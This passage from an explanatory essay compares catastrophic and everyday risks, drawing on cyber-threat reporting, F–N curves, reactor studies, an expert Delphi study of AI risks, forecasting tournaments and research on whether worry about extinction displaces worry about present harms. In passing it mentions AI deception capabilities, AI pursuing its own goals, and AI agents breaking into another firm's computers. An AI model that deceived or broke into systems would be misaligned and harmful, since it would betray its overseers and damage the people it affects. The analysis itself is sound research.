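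Maschmeyer and colleagues checked whether company reports give civil society little coverage because hackers seldom attack it. They looked at APT28, a hacking group linked to Russian military intelligence. Civil society made up 21 per cent of the targets in one of the group's campaigns and 36 per cent in another. But of 57 company reports on APT28, only 15 mentioned civil society, and two gave it priority. Somebody who relied on these reports would have thought that activists and journalists were occasional victims.

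The researchers argue that this is because the reports are advertisements. Companies give them away and sell fuller reports and protection to customers who can afford them. A dramatic account of an attack on a ministry may impress other ministries, but a small charity is unlikely to become a customer. A researcher then working at the security company Kaspersky described the purpose of such reports as a "PR-coup".

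The companies might instead have missed attacks on activists because activists don't use their products. This explanation is hard to rule out, but it does not fit every case. Trend Micro's report on a group known as Tropic Trooper described the group's targets as governments, health care, transport and high-tech industries. The technical appendix listed a web address that referred to Tibetan news, a sign that the hackers were also after Tibetan activists, but the main text did not discuss it.

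Maschmeyer and colleagues say their data do not allow a causal analysis. They also have their own interests. Deibert directs Citizen Lab, whose reports supply much of the comparison. The study's funders included the Ford Foundation and the Open Society Foundations, which support civil society groups. The researchers acknowledge that independent centres have the opposite bias and give priority to civil society.

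The companies wrote a great deal about ordinary cybercrime and corporate espionage, whose victims can pay for protection. A preference for catastrophes therefore does not fully explain why they passed over spyware on dissidents' phones, which is also an everyday harm.

### Who writes papers with whom

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) tried to measure how separate the two AI communities are. They searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 keywords typical of safety and 102 typical of ethics. They then used a language model to discard irrelevant papers, which left 6,442. A paper whose keywords all came from one list counted as pure safety or pure ethics, and any other paper counted as mixed. They labelled authors in the same way, using the keywords in all their papers.

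They then drew a network in which a link joins two authors who have written a paper together, leaving out anyone with only one paper. Their main measure, *homophily*, is the share of links that join people with the same label. It came to 83.1 per cent overall, 73.5 per cent for safety researchers and 68.2 per cent for ethics researchers. It may seem odd that the overall figure is higher than both of the others, but simple arithmetic explains it. Out of every 100 links, there must be roughly:

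- 47 between two safety researchers
- 36 between two ethics researchers
- 17 between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher

Of the 100 links, 83 stay within one field. The share is lower for each field taken separately, because the 17 links between the fields are included in both totals. Safety researchers take part in 64 links, of which 47 (73 per cent) are with each other, and ethics researchers take part in 53, of which 36 (68 per cent) are with each other. If people with these numbers of links had chosen partners without regard to field, only about half the links would have stayed within one field, so the separation is considerable.

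However, Roytburg and Miller classed 51 per cent of the authors in this network as mixed, and the 100 links don't account for them. The published percentages are consistent only if the calculation left mixed authors out or assigned each one to a side. Either way, 83.1 per cent poorly describes a network in which half the authors have used keywords from both lists.

The keywords also make the labels rather arbitrary. "Interpretability" and "testing" are on the safety list, while "transparency" and "misinformation" are on the ethics list. A paper on racial bias that mentions testing would count as mixed. Two researchers trying to understand the same opaque system might get different labels because one writes "interpretability" and the other "transparency".

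According to the paper's abstract, 5 per cent of papers account for more than 85 per cent of the connections between the fields, but the detailed results give this figure for authors instead. Roytburg and Miller traced the shortest chains of co-authors connecting safety researchers to ethics researchers, and found that the 5 per cent of authors with the most links accounted for 88.1 per cent of those chains. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4 per cent. Nearly all of the concentration therefore comes from a few people writing papers with many others, rather than from the division between safety and ethics.

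Another of their measures suggests a milder separation. Co-authorship chains of five steps or fewer connected 16.9 per cent of pairs made up of a safety researcher and an ethics researcher, compared with 21.5 per cent with random labels. But such chains connected only 15 per cent of pairs of ethics researchers, so an ethics researcher was slightly more likely to have a short chain to a safety researcher than to another ethics researcher.

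Roytburg and Miller blame the divide on separate conferences, funding and university departments. This is plausible, but they did not collect data on funding, and people who already disagree about which risks matter may prefer not to write papers together. Their sample also leaves out preprints and companies' technical reports.

### When a group has social reasons to fear a real danger

A danger can be real even when believing in it serves a group's interests. Hacking made this objection to *Risk and Culture* using one of its own examples. The Hima, cattle herders in Uganda, believed that anyone who ate vegetables and then drank milk without first fasting and purging would harm the cows. The rule stopped neighbouring farmers, who ate vegetables, from keeping cattle. Hacking pointed out that vegetables in a herder's stomach don't generally make cows sick, but most industrial pollutants do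 cause discomfort or disease.

He also cited a 1978 British government report on a liquefied natural gas plant on an island in the Thames. The estimated chance of an accident there killing more than 1,500 people was 1 in 1,000 a year, which means at least 1.5 expected deaths a year. People living nearby had good reason to be afraid, whatever groups they belonged to.

A critic needs a measure of harm that is independent of the community to show that its priorities are wrong. The figures on APT28's targets are a rough measure of this kind, and they suggest that the companies gave civil society too little attention. The co-authorship study has no such measure, so it can't show whether too many or too few people work on AI safety. The survey of scientists also doesn't show who was right about nuclear power. The life scientists may have known more about what radiation does to the body, and the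 engineers more about how reactors work.

A society may benefit from groups with different biases. Douglas and Wildavsky admitted to a bias towards established institutions and wanted those institutions to become more resilient. Hacking replied that their analysis could equally support many more protest groups, which would force people to notice new dangers in time. Citizen Lab found the spyware on Abdulaziz's phone only because it was already investigating human rights abuses involving the spyware's maker.

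## Whether rare disasters and everyday harms can be measured on one scale

Since the 1960s, engineers have had a way to measure the harm from fatal accidents that does not depend on any risk community's priorities. It plots frequent small accidents and rare large ones on the same graph, and some regulators use it to judge whether a chemical plant is too dangerous for its neighbours. It is less reliable for disasters that have never happened and for harms other than death.

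### How engineers compare small and large accidents

An *F–N curve* shows how many times a year accidents are expected to kill at least N people. To draw one for a plant, engineers list the possible accidents and estimate the frequency and death toll of each. For each N, they add up the frequencies of the accidents that would kill at least N people. Suppose a plant is expected to have a leak that kills 5 people once in 1,000 years and an explosion that kills 200 once in a million years. Its curve stays at about 1 in 1,000 a year up to 5 deaths, then drops to 1 in a million a year until it ends at 200 deaths.

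The regulator draws a limit that the curve should stay below. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, gives the general form:

F(N) ≤ C / N^α

Here C is the highest frequency allowed for accidents that kill at least one person, and α sets how steeply the limit falls as the number of deaths rises. With α = 1, accidents ten times as deadly must be ten times rarer, so the expected deaths stay the same. With α = 2, they must be a hundred times rarer.

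The Dutch guideline for hazardous plants uses C = 0.001 and α = 2:

- 10 or more deaths: 0.001 / 10² = 1 in 100,000 a year
- 100 or more deaths: 0.001 / 100² = 1 in 10 million a year

The guideline allows up to 0.0001 expected deaths a year from an accident that kills exactly 10 people, but only 0.00001 from one that kills 100. In effect, it treats each death in the larger accident as ten times as serious as one in the smaller accident.

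Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, is far more permissive. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* calls a risk from a major industrial site intolerable if an accident killing 50 or more people is likelier than 1 in 5,000 a year. That gives only one point on the graph. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for inspectors of chemical sites and since withdrawn, extends it with α = 1. The two countries' limits then compare as follows:

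| Deaths in one accident | Dutch guideline: at most once in | British criterion, extended: at most once in |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 100,000 years | 1,000 years |
| 50 or more | 2.5 million years | 5,000 years |
| 100 or more | 10 million years | 10,000 years |
| 1,000 or more | 1 billion years | 100,000 years |

The plant with the leak and the explosion would meet the British limit. In the Netherlands, the leak would be 25 times as frequent as the limit allows, and the explosion 40 times. An engineer who started with the larger breach would therefore reduce the risk of an explosion first, even though the leak kills 25 times as many people on average over time.

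In both countries, a risk below the line may still have to be justified or reduced. The Dutch line is a guide value rather than a hard legal limit, according to NIPV, the Dutch institute for public safety. Local authorities have to justify a risk above the line and, according to TU Delft, a risk below it too. British operators whose risk is below the limit still have to make any improvement whose cost is not grossly out of proportion to its benefit. HSE estimated in the 2000s that about 50 of some 1,400 major-hazard sites exceeded its criterion.

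The British figure came from a political decision about Canvey Island in the Thames, the site of Hacking's gas plant. Parliament discussed the risk from the island's industrial installations, and ministers judged it just tolerable after improvements. HSE warns that the criterion may not suit a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. It also says there is no agreed way to weigh a child's death against an elderly person's, or a death from cancer against one from another cause.

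An F–N curve also doesn't show who bears the risk, so regulators set separate limits for individuals. The Dutch limit for people in houses and schools near a hazardous plant is a 1 in a million chance of death a year. An example from TU Delft shows why a limit on individual risk isn't enough either. If a car has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of killing someone through a technical fault, 1,000 such cars would cause one death a century on average, while 10 million would cause 100 a year, even though each driver's risk is the same. Dutch flood engineers therefore calculate one limit for individuals, one for large accidents and one from costs and benefits, and can apply whichever is strictest.

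Regulators sometimes act on a risk even when its measured level is low enough to accept. In the late 1990s, gas fires, explosions and carbon monoxide killed about 1 in 1.5 million people in Britain each year, which is below the level HSE regards as broadly acceptable. HSE still made gas safety a target for enforcement and publicity, because some of the victims were tenants whose landlords had avoided paying for a simple check.

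### Whether people mind deaths more when they come together

A limit with α = 2 counts deaths in large accidents more heavily, which needs some justification. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission wrote that the public seemed to accept "a much greater social impact from many small accidents" than from rare severe ones. Dutch engineers built a similar assumption into a proposed national standard, which adds three standard deviations to the expected number of deaths. By that formula, Technology A, with its steady 1,000 deaths a year, would score about 1,100, while Technology B, with the same expected deaths, would score about 96,000.

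Most experiments have not found catastrophe aversion, which Rheinberger and Treich (2016) define as a preference, between two risks with the same expected deaths, for the one whose possible death toll varies less. Their paper, *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, reviewed studies that asked people to choose between risks to other people's lives. Of the 19 results in its table, three showed catastrophe aversion, three were mixed, and 13 showed the opposite, a preference for the risk that could kill more people at once.

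Michael Jones-Lee and Graham Loomes asked 222 people about safety on the London Underground. Only 20 per cent agreed that 25 to 30 deaths in one accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents, while 67 per cent thought the separate accidents were worse. In a Swedish study of traffic safety, the public preferred to prevent frequent accidents with one death each, but officials were split about evenly.

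Some of the 13 results are weaker evidence than they look. Robin Keller and Rakesh Sarin asked 53 people to divide a scarce serum among 100 islanders, half of them northerners and half southerners. If everyone got the same dose, each would have a 10 per cent chance of dying. If only the northerners got it, they would have a 5 per cent chance and the southerners 15 per cent. Either way, ten people would die on average. All but one person chose equal doses. This counts as accepting catastrophe because the death toll varies more with equal doses, but the standard deviation is 3.0 deaths instead of 2.96, a difference too small for anyone to notice. People were almost certainly choosing the fairer option, and when Keller and Sarin asked which option was fairer, the answers nearly matched the choices.

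People's choices between certain and uncertain losses also depend on how the outcomes are worded. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, a disease threatens to kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 of them for certain, and the other has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The certain result was chosen by 72 per cent of people when the outcomes were described as lives saved, but by only 22 per cent when the same outcomes were described as deaths. James Druckman later gave people both descriptions at once, and 43 per cent chose the certain result.

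The type of hazard may also matter. In his own study of road accidents, Rheinberger found that people cared more about how often accidents happened than about how many people each one killed. He estimated that they would consider one crash that killed 100 people about as bad as 48 crashes that killed one person each. Kenshi Itaoka and colleagues, who studied electricity generation, found strong aversion to a nuclear disaster, which fits Slovic's finding that nuclear power inspires unusual dread. A regulator who wanted to follow public feeling might therefore need a different α for each technology.

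These choices were all hypothetical and most involved fewer than 1,000 deaths, so they reveal little about how people would weigh the loss of a whole society. But they undermine the claim that the public generally wants a steeper limit. HSE told its inspectors that research had cast doubt on giving extra weight to large accidents, and that they should use expected deaths instead.

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis gives no extra weight to large accidents because it multiplies expected deaths by a fixed value per life. In his 2004 book *Catastrophe*, the American judge Richard Posner added weight by valuing each life at $28 million to reflect the horror of extinction. Rheinberger and Treich give the US Environmental Protection Agency's usual figure as about $8 million. At Posner's value, the loss of a future population of 12 billion came to $336 quadrillion. Other authors have called even this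 total far too low.

Avoiding catastrophe can also conflict with fairness. Suppose that a coin toss decides the fate of two people, and compare three versions:

- Heads, both live. Tails, both die.
- Heads, the first person dies. Tails, the second dies.
- The second person dies whichever way the coin lands.

Each version has one expected death, so they are equal if only deaths are counted. Someone who wants to avoid the largest loss will reject the version in which both may die, while someone who wants people to share the same fate will prefer it. The economist Thomas Schelling gave the example of a family of four who must fly when one of four planes is defective. He thought they should take the same plane, because then nobody would be left to grieve. Only the third version is unfair before the coin lands, and it most resembles many everyday harms, in which the same people lose each time.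 Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues concluded that a planner can achieve only one of three goals: the fewest deaths, a fair spread of risk or the avoidance of catastrophe.

### What the reactor studies got right and wrong

Nuclear engineers had to estimate the frequency of accidents that had never happened. There have since been enough accidents to check their work.

In 1957 the Brookhaven National Laboratory report WASH-740 estimated that the worst accident at a large reactor could cause up to 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion in property damage. It did not calculate the probability of such an accident, and experts' guesses ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion per reactor per year. Multiplying these guesses by the worst-case death toll gives between one expected death per reactor every 30 years and one every 300,000 years. The study was therefore almost useless for comparing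 reactors with coal mines or cars. Later that year, Congress limited the industry's liability for an accident to $560 million, about a twelfth of the worst-case property damage.

In the 1960s, reactor designers divided accidents into "credible" ones, which a reactor had to withstand, and "incredible" ones, which they could ignore. F. R. Farmer of the UK Atomic Energy Authority objected in 1967 that there was no sharp division between the two. He proposed a line that set a permitted frequency for every size of radioactive release, an early form of the F–N limit. Its slope corresponded to α = 1.5, so a release ten times larger had to be about 32 times rarer.

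The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, also called WASH-1400, was the first full attempt to calculate the probabilities. Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led a team that traced how failed pumps, stuck valves and operators' mistakes could combine to melt a reactor's core. They estimated the chance of a meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, and expected most meltdowns to kill few people, if any. The summary plotted F–N curves for 100 reactors beside those for fires, dam failures and plane crashes. It put the risk of 1,000 deaths from reactors at about 1 in a million a year, roughly the same as from meteorites.

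That comparison counted only people who would die soon after the accident. In the worst case the team considered, 3,300 people would die quickly and about 45,000 would die of cancer over the following decades. Most of the harm from such a catastrophe would then resemble the harm from ordinary pollution, spread thinly over many years and hard to trace to its cause. The F–N curve includes this harm only if the engineer chooses to count the delayed deaths.

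In 1978 a review panel under the physicist Harold Lewis praised the method of Norman Rasmussen's reactor safety study but said it could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low. The panel was sure that the stated margin of error, about a factor of five either way, was much too small. In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary. Two months later, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, a valve stuck open, operators misread the situation and turned down the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. Rasmussen's team had warned that small leaks and human error were more dangerous than the large pipe breaks on which regulators had concentrated.

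Power reactors worldwide have now run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. If the 1975 estimate of one meltdown per 20,000 reactor-years were right, we would expect about one meltdown so far. Leaving aside smaller accidents and experimental reactors, there have been five: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima in 2011. A tsunami caused all three at Fukushima, so it is fairer to count three accidents. Under the 1975 estimate, the chance of at least three would be about 8 per cent.

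The true rate was therefore probably higher than the study's central figure, but perhaps within its factor of five, which is respectable for a forecast of something so rare. However, the team had analysed two American designs, and Chernobyl's was a quite different Soviet one. They had also treated reactors one at a time, which poorly suited a single wave that disabled several. The death tolls are harder to check. Chernobyl killed about 30 workers and firefighters within months. In 2005 a UN-backed group projected that radiation would eventually kill up to 4,000 of the people most exposed, so the accident could be plotted on an F–N curve at either 30 deaths or 4,000.

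### What 272 experts made of AI's risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent attempt to put AI's catastrophic and everyday harms on one scale. It is a *Delphi study*, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Between September and November 2025, the researchers questioned 272 experts about 24 risks, from discrimination to AI-designed weapons. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years.

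If companies and governments took no new precautions, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. The highest were dangerous capabilities, such as deception and skill at hacking (21.5 per cent), and weapons and cyberattacks (21.0 per cent). When they assumed "pragmatic" precautions, five risks stayed above 10 per cent:

- dangerous capabilities, 12 per cent
- weapons and cyberattacks, 12 per cent
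- environmental harm, 12 per cent
- inequality and unemployment, 11 per cent
- concentration of power, 11 per cent

Two of these, environmental harm and inequality, are usually listed as everyday harms. AI systems pursuing goals of their own ranked lower, at 9 per cent. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) likewise includes environmental damage among six catastrophic risks, alongside biological weapons and loss of control. If these experts are right, prioritising catastrophic risks would not mean neglecting jobs and pollution.

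The result depends heavily on what counts as a catastrophe, though. An outcome qualified if it killed more than a million people or cost at least $100 billion. At the $13 million per life used earlier for the cost-benefit case, $100 billion is equivalent to about 7,700 deaths, so the death threshold is 130 times as high as the financial one. Two million people each losing a year's pay of $50,000 would reach the financial threshold without any deaths. The scale labels this level "economic collapse", but $100 billion is less than a thousandth of what the world produces in a year.

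Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a pilot because some risks already did more damage than that every year. This left a gap in the scale, where a loss of $50 billion fits no level. They also acknowledge that "authoritarian lock-in", which counts as catastrophic, might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. Nobody knows which kind of catastrophe an expert had in mind when rating inequality or environmental harm, so the high scores for these risks don't establish that either could kill as many people as a pandemic.

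The study's average severity scores, which run from 1 to 5, are even less suitable for comparing risks. A harm certain to kill 1,000 people would score 4. One with an even chance of killing nobody or two million would average 3, although its expected death toll is a thousand times higher. This helps to explain why false information and dangerous capabilities had similar scores, 3.44 and 3.49, although their chances of catastrophe were 12.8 and 21.5 per cent.

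Different people also rated different risks. Only 34 of the experts claimed expertise in environmental harm, while 125 claimed it in AI pursuing its own goals. People who specialise in a danger may well worry about it more than others. When Saeri and colleagues let everybody choose three top concerns from the full list, no risk got more than 27 per cent. Excessive reliance on AI ranked eighth in these choices but only twentieth by severity.

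The 18 scores also do not mean that catastrophe is almost certain, because the risks overlap a great deal. An AI-assisted biological attack, for example, could count as a weapon, a dangerous capability and the result of a race between companies. If the risks were independent and each had a 10 per cent chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85 per cent. But if most of the scores refer to the same few events, the combined chance could be little higher than that of the most likely risk.

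The study didn't cover how much it would cost to reduce each risk or which measures would work. A funder would need to know both before using the ranking.

### Why forecasters and AI experts disagree

Saeri and colleagues warn that their panelists were specialists in AI risk with no record of accurate forecasting. In other studies, specialists have often given extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than *superforecasters* have. Superforecasters are people who have predicted ordinary political and economic events unusually well.

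The best-known comparison is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which AI experts and superforecasters spent months making forecasts and arguing about them. By the end, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. The Forecasting Research Institute, which organised the tournament, then brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks in 2023. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 per cent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1 to 0.12 per cent. The groups were much closer, at 40 and 30 per cent, when asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of bad outcomes. Much of the dispute was therefore about how soon things could go wrong.

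The superforecasters' good record did not carry over well to AI. In 2022 they gave a 2.3 per cent chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while the experts gave 8.6 per cent. AI reached that standard in July 2025. In September the institute reported that the two groups had been about equally accurate overall on the questions settled so far, and that people's accuracy had no clear relation to how likely they thought extinction was. The sceptics had underestimated AI's progress more, but this doesn't show that they underestimated its danger.

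By 2026 experts and superforecasters roughly agreed about when very capable AI would arrive. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the institute asked for the year when AI would outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming this happened by 2100. The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047. If the two groups still disagree as much about extinction, it is probably because they disagree about what such systems would do and whether people could control them.

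The Delphi results can't settle whether rare disasters and everyday harms can be measured on one scale. Saeri and colleagues describe the results as broadly consistent, to within a factor of ten, with estimates from forecasting platforms, but the question they cite uses a threshold of 1,000 deaths or a $200 billion loss. Tournament forecasters gave AI only a 0.01 to 0.35 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, but for them a catastrophe meant at least 800 million deaths. Until the Delphi participants and the tournament forecasters answer the same question, nobody can tell how much of the gap between their estimates comes from different beliefs and how much from different thresholds.

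The remaining disagreement is large enough to change the order of priorities. The experts' 3 per cent implies about 3 million expected deaths a year between 2022 and 2100, more than twice the number from road crashes, while the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent implies about 390,000 a year, a third of the road crash number.

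## Whether worry about catastrophe displaces worry about everyday harms

Researchers can test the distraction hypothesis without knowing how likely an AI catastrophe is. The hypothesis remains popular, and critics as different as Mollick and Gebru rely on some version of it. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) calls the existential-risk thesis an "ideological distraction" from surveillance and from the concentration of computing power in a few companies. But people who make this claim seldom specify whether everyday harms are losing the public's worry, space in the news, or money and legislators' time.

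### The argument in premises

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct the argument from editorials, blog posts and interviews. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- Hype about AI and investment in it increase.
- Technology executives dominate policy discussions while asking to regulate themselves.
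- AI companies steer public debate towards future risks.
- Politicians concentrate on laws for AI that nobody has built yet.

The second premise is that talk with these effects distracts from the harms AI causes today. The conclusion follows from the two premises, so anyone who rejects it must reject at least one of them.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt both premises. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT's success explains both the investment and the alarm. Executives also dominated debates about tobacco and energy, where they usually played the risks down. Against the second premise, they argue that attention to one risk does not always reduce attention to another, and that rules for today's systems may make later ones safer too. They accept that there are some trade-offs. For example, removing prejudice from training data might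 do nothing to stop a system from pursuing goals of its own.

This shows only that the argument lacks support, not that it is false. Some of the counter-examples are also weak. To show that companies care about present harms, Swoboda and colleagues cite Google's chief executive, who called biased pictures from its Gemini model "unacceptable". But a company can apologise for an embarrassing fault and still prefer that legislators discuss something else. Risto Uuk, one of the team, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter asking for a pause.

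None of the four effects concerns what ordinary people worry about. Newspapers could stop covering biased hiring software while people worried about it as much as ever, and a foundation could move its money without any change in public opinion. Evidence about worry therefore tests only part of the hypothesis.

### What people thought after reading about extinction

The most direct test is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in total. Study 1 had 3,000 Americans, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans.

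In each study, one group read five headlines, with short opening texts, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about AI's immediate risks, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep differences in tone from affecting the results. People then rated whether AI was capable of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

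The table compares people who read the existential headlines with the control group. The adjusted p-value is roughly how often chance alone would produce an effect at least that large, corrected for the number of tests. The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses, and even if none were true, three or four would pass the usual 5 per cent test by chance.

| What people rated | Study and scale | Effect of existential headlines | Adjusted p |
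|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | Study 1, 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| | Study 3, 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | Study 1, 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | Study 3, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Study 2, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
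| Impact of immediate harm | Study 2, 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of existential harm, but did not consistently change what they thought of immediate harms. In Study 3, people in every group rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, and rated the two about equal in impact.

Only the 0.42-point drop in Study 2 favours the distraction hypothesis. After reading about extinction, people thought immediate harms would matter less if they happened, as though the harms looked small by comparison. The drop narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance and did not recur in the larger Study 3. Study 3's figures imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so a true fall of more than 0.2 points is unlikely on that evidence. A simple average of the two studies gives a fall of about 0.16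 points on a ten-point scale. If extinction stories do make everyday harms seem less serious, the effect is probably small.

Some readers have found the opposite effect in the same data. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a blog post, calls the experiments "rather definitive" and suggests that existential headlines clearly increased concern about immediate harms. Only Study 1 supports that claim after correction for multiple tests. The post also quotes Arvind Narayanan, one of the 2023 critics, admitting he was "wrong about the distraction argument". He had changed his position more than a year before the experiments appeared in print.

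The experiments have several limits. Participants read five headlines once and answered questions immediately afterwards, whereas the public has heard warnings about AI for years. Participants also reported their opinions on a survey website, which is not the same as voting or giving money. The samples were balanced by gender and political leaning, but people who take online surveys may know more about AI than the general public. All three studies took place two years before the break-ins and resignations of 2026 made the danger seem more immediate.

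A more basic limit is that nobody in the experiments had to skip stories about other harms to read about extinction. On a real front page, a story about extinction may take the place of one about wrongful arrests. The rating scales also let people give every harm the highest rating. Hoes and Gilardi did ask people in the first two studies to rank outcomes and to sign a petition, but their published test of the distraction hypothesis uses the ratings. The experiments therefore provide good evidence that reading about one danger doesn't directly make people less worried about another, but they can't show what happens when the two compete for space in the news.

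### Worry during a pandemic and a war

Psychologists have for decades studied a broader question: whether people who worry more about one threat worry less about others. The hypothesis that they do is called the *finite pool of worry* and is associated with the psychologist Elke Weber. It gained early support when concern about climate change fell in Britain and the United States during the recession that began in 2008. COVID-19 then provided a much larger test.

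Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020, when the country had been in lockdown for about three months. On three of four measures, respondents considered climate change as serious as they had before. The fourth measure was its seriousness for "you and your family", and the average rating fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. When asked which was the bigger threat to the world's future, 55 per cent chose climate change and 33 per cent chose COVID-19.

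The panel is strong evidence because it surveyed the same people twice, although a third of the original 2,777 did not answer the second survey. Climate protests and Australian wildfires between the two surveys might also have hidden some displacement by raising worry. The researchers doubt this, because people who had heard about these events had not become more worried than others.

Online discussion changed much more. Evensen and colleagues found that tweets containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145 per cent of British tweets with a known location to 0.064 per cent once the pandemic began. *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change* (Spisak, State and colleagues, 2022) reported that the typical daily share of Facebook links in the United States that mentioned climate change or global warming fell by 80 per cent in spring 2020. The number of these links fell too,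 so the decline in their share was not only due to an increase in COVID-19 posts. Sharing recovered briefly that autumn, during record wildfires.

In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) found that attention to climate change fell in the United States, Italy and China as attention to COVID-19 rose, but worry about climate change did not fall. They concluded that attention may be finite even if worry is not. The result is more persuasive because Weber was one of the researchers.

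The political scientists Oleg Smirnov and Pei-Hsun Hsieh reached a different conclusion in *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry* (2022). They found fewer tweets about climate change on days with more COVID-19 cases and deaths, and those tweets expressed less fear and anger. Their university announced the result under the headline *Study Shows Pandemic Led to Less Public Concern About Climate Change* (2022), a broader claim than tweets can support. The most frightened people may have stopped tweeting about the climate but remained just as afraid of it. *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19* (2025), a larger analysis of nearly 24 million tweets, found the same decline in fear, which was strongest in 2020 and weakened over the next two years.

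Survey questions about climate change bring it to mind, while tweets show what people raise without prompting. A politician who watches what voters talk about could therefore conclude that they no longer care about a problem, even though they would say they do if asked.

Ukrainians whose lives the war had affected most were also more likely to be highly worried about extreme weather linked to climate change, although war might be expected to leave people less capacity for other worries. *Beyond the finite pool of worry* (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025) reports a telephone survey of 2,014 Ukrainian adults in autumn 2023. Of those who said the war had changed their lives completely, 56 per cent were highly worried, compared with 44 per cent of those it had affected least. After allowing for age, sex and region, the most affected group had 2.4 times the odds of reporting high rather than low worry.

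Błaszczyk and Dyczek suggest that severe crises make people more alert to other dangers. But they surveyed people only once and had no figures from before the war, so generally anxious people may have given high answers to both questions. People may also have been thinking of environmental damage from the war itself. The survey makes it hard to believe that worry is strictly finite, but it doesn't show that one fear causes another.

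Climate change is a potential catastrophe, so these studies are an imperfect guide to how worry about a catastrophe affects worry about everyday harms. A study of air pollution in Nanjing, China, is a closer match. *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* (Liu, Bi and colleagues, 2026) compared a survey from 2018–2019 with another from 2022 and found that residents saw air pollution as less of a risk during the pandemic. The air had also become cleaner, but people's estimated exposure did not predict how risky they thought the pollution was. The researchers concluded that COVID-19 had displaced some of the concern about air pollution.

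This is the best evidence of displacement among these studies, but the two surveys had different respondents, and the first was conducted in person and the second online. Liu and colleagues also cite a worldwide poll in which the share of people who named pollution as the greatest threat in their daily lives fell from 0.62 to 0.38 per cent between 2019 and 2021. But the poll allowed only one answer, so anyone who switched to disease had to drop whatever they would have named before.

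COVID-19 was also an emergency that people were living through, and it had little to do with air pollution. The catastrophic and everyday harms of AI come from the same technology, and often the same companies. Someone who distrusts a company because its AI agents broke into another firm's computers may also trust its hiring software less. So worry about one AI risk would probably displace worry about another less than the pandemic studies suggest.

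### Competition for space in the news

In 1988 the sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk argued that social problems compete for places in "public arenas", such as newspapers and legislatures, each with a limited *carrying capacity*. Zhu (1992) reported in *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction* that an American evening newscast had about 22 minutes for 12 to 15 stories, and that the *New York Times* usually put seven or eight on its front page. Survey respondents who could name as many important issues as they liked named four or five at most on average.

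Zhu turned this idea into a model of *agenda-setting*, the process by which issues gain or lose attention. In simplified form:

Change in concern about an issue = b × (coverage of the issue × concern about its rivals) − c × (coverage of its rivals × concern about the issue)

The first term counts people the coverage draws from other issues, and the second counts people drawn back to those issues. The constants b and c measure how strongly coverage attracts people. If 30 per cent of the public worries most about the budget deficit and 10 per cent about a war, a story about the war can draw from three times as many people as a story about the deficit.

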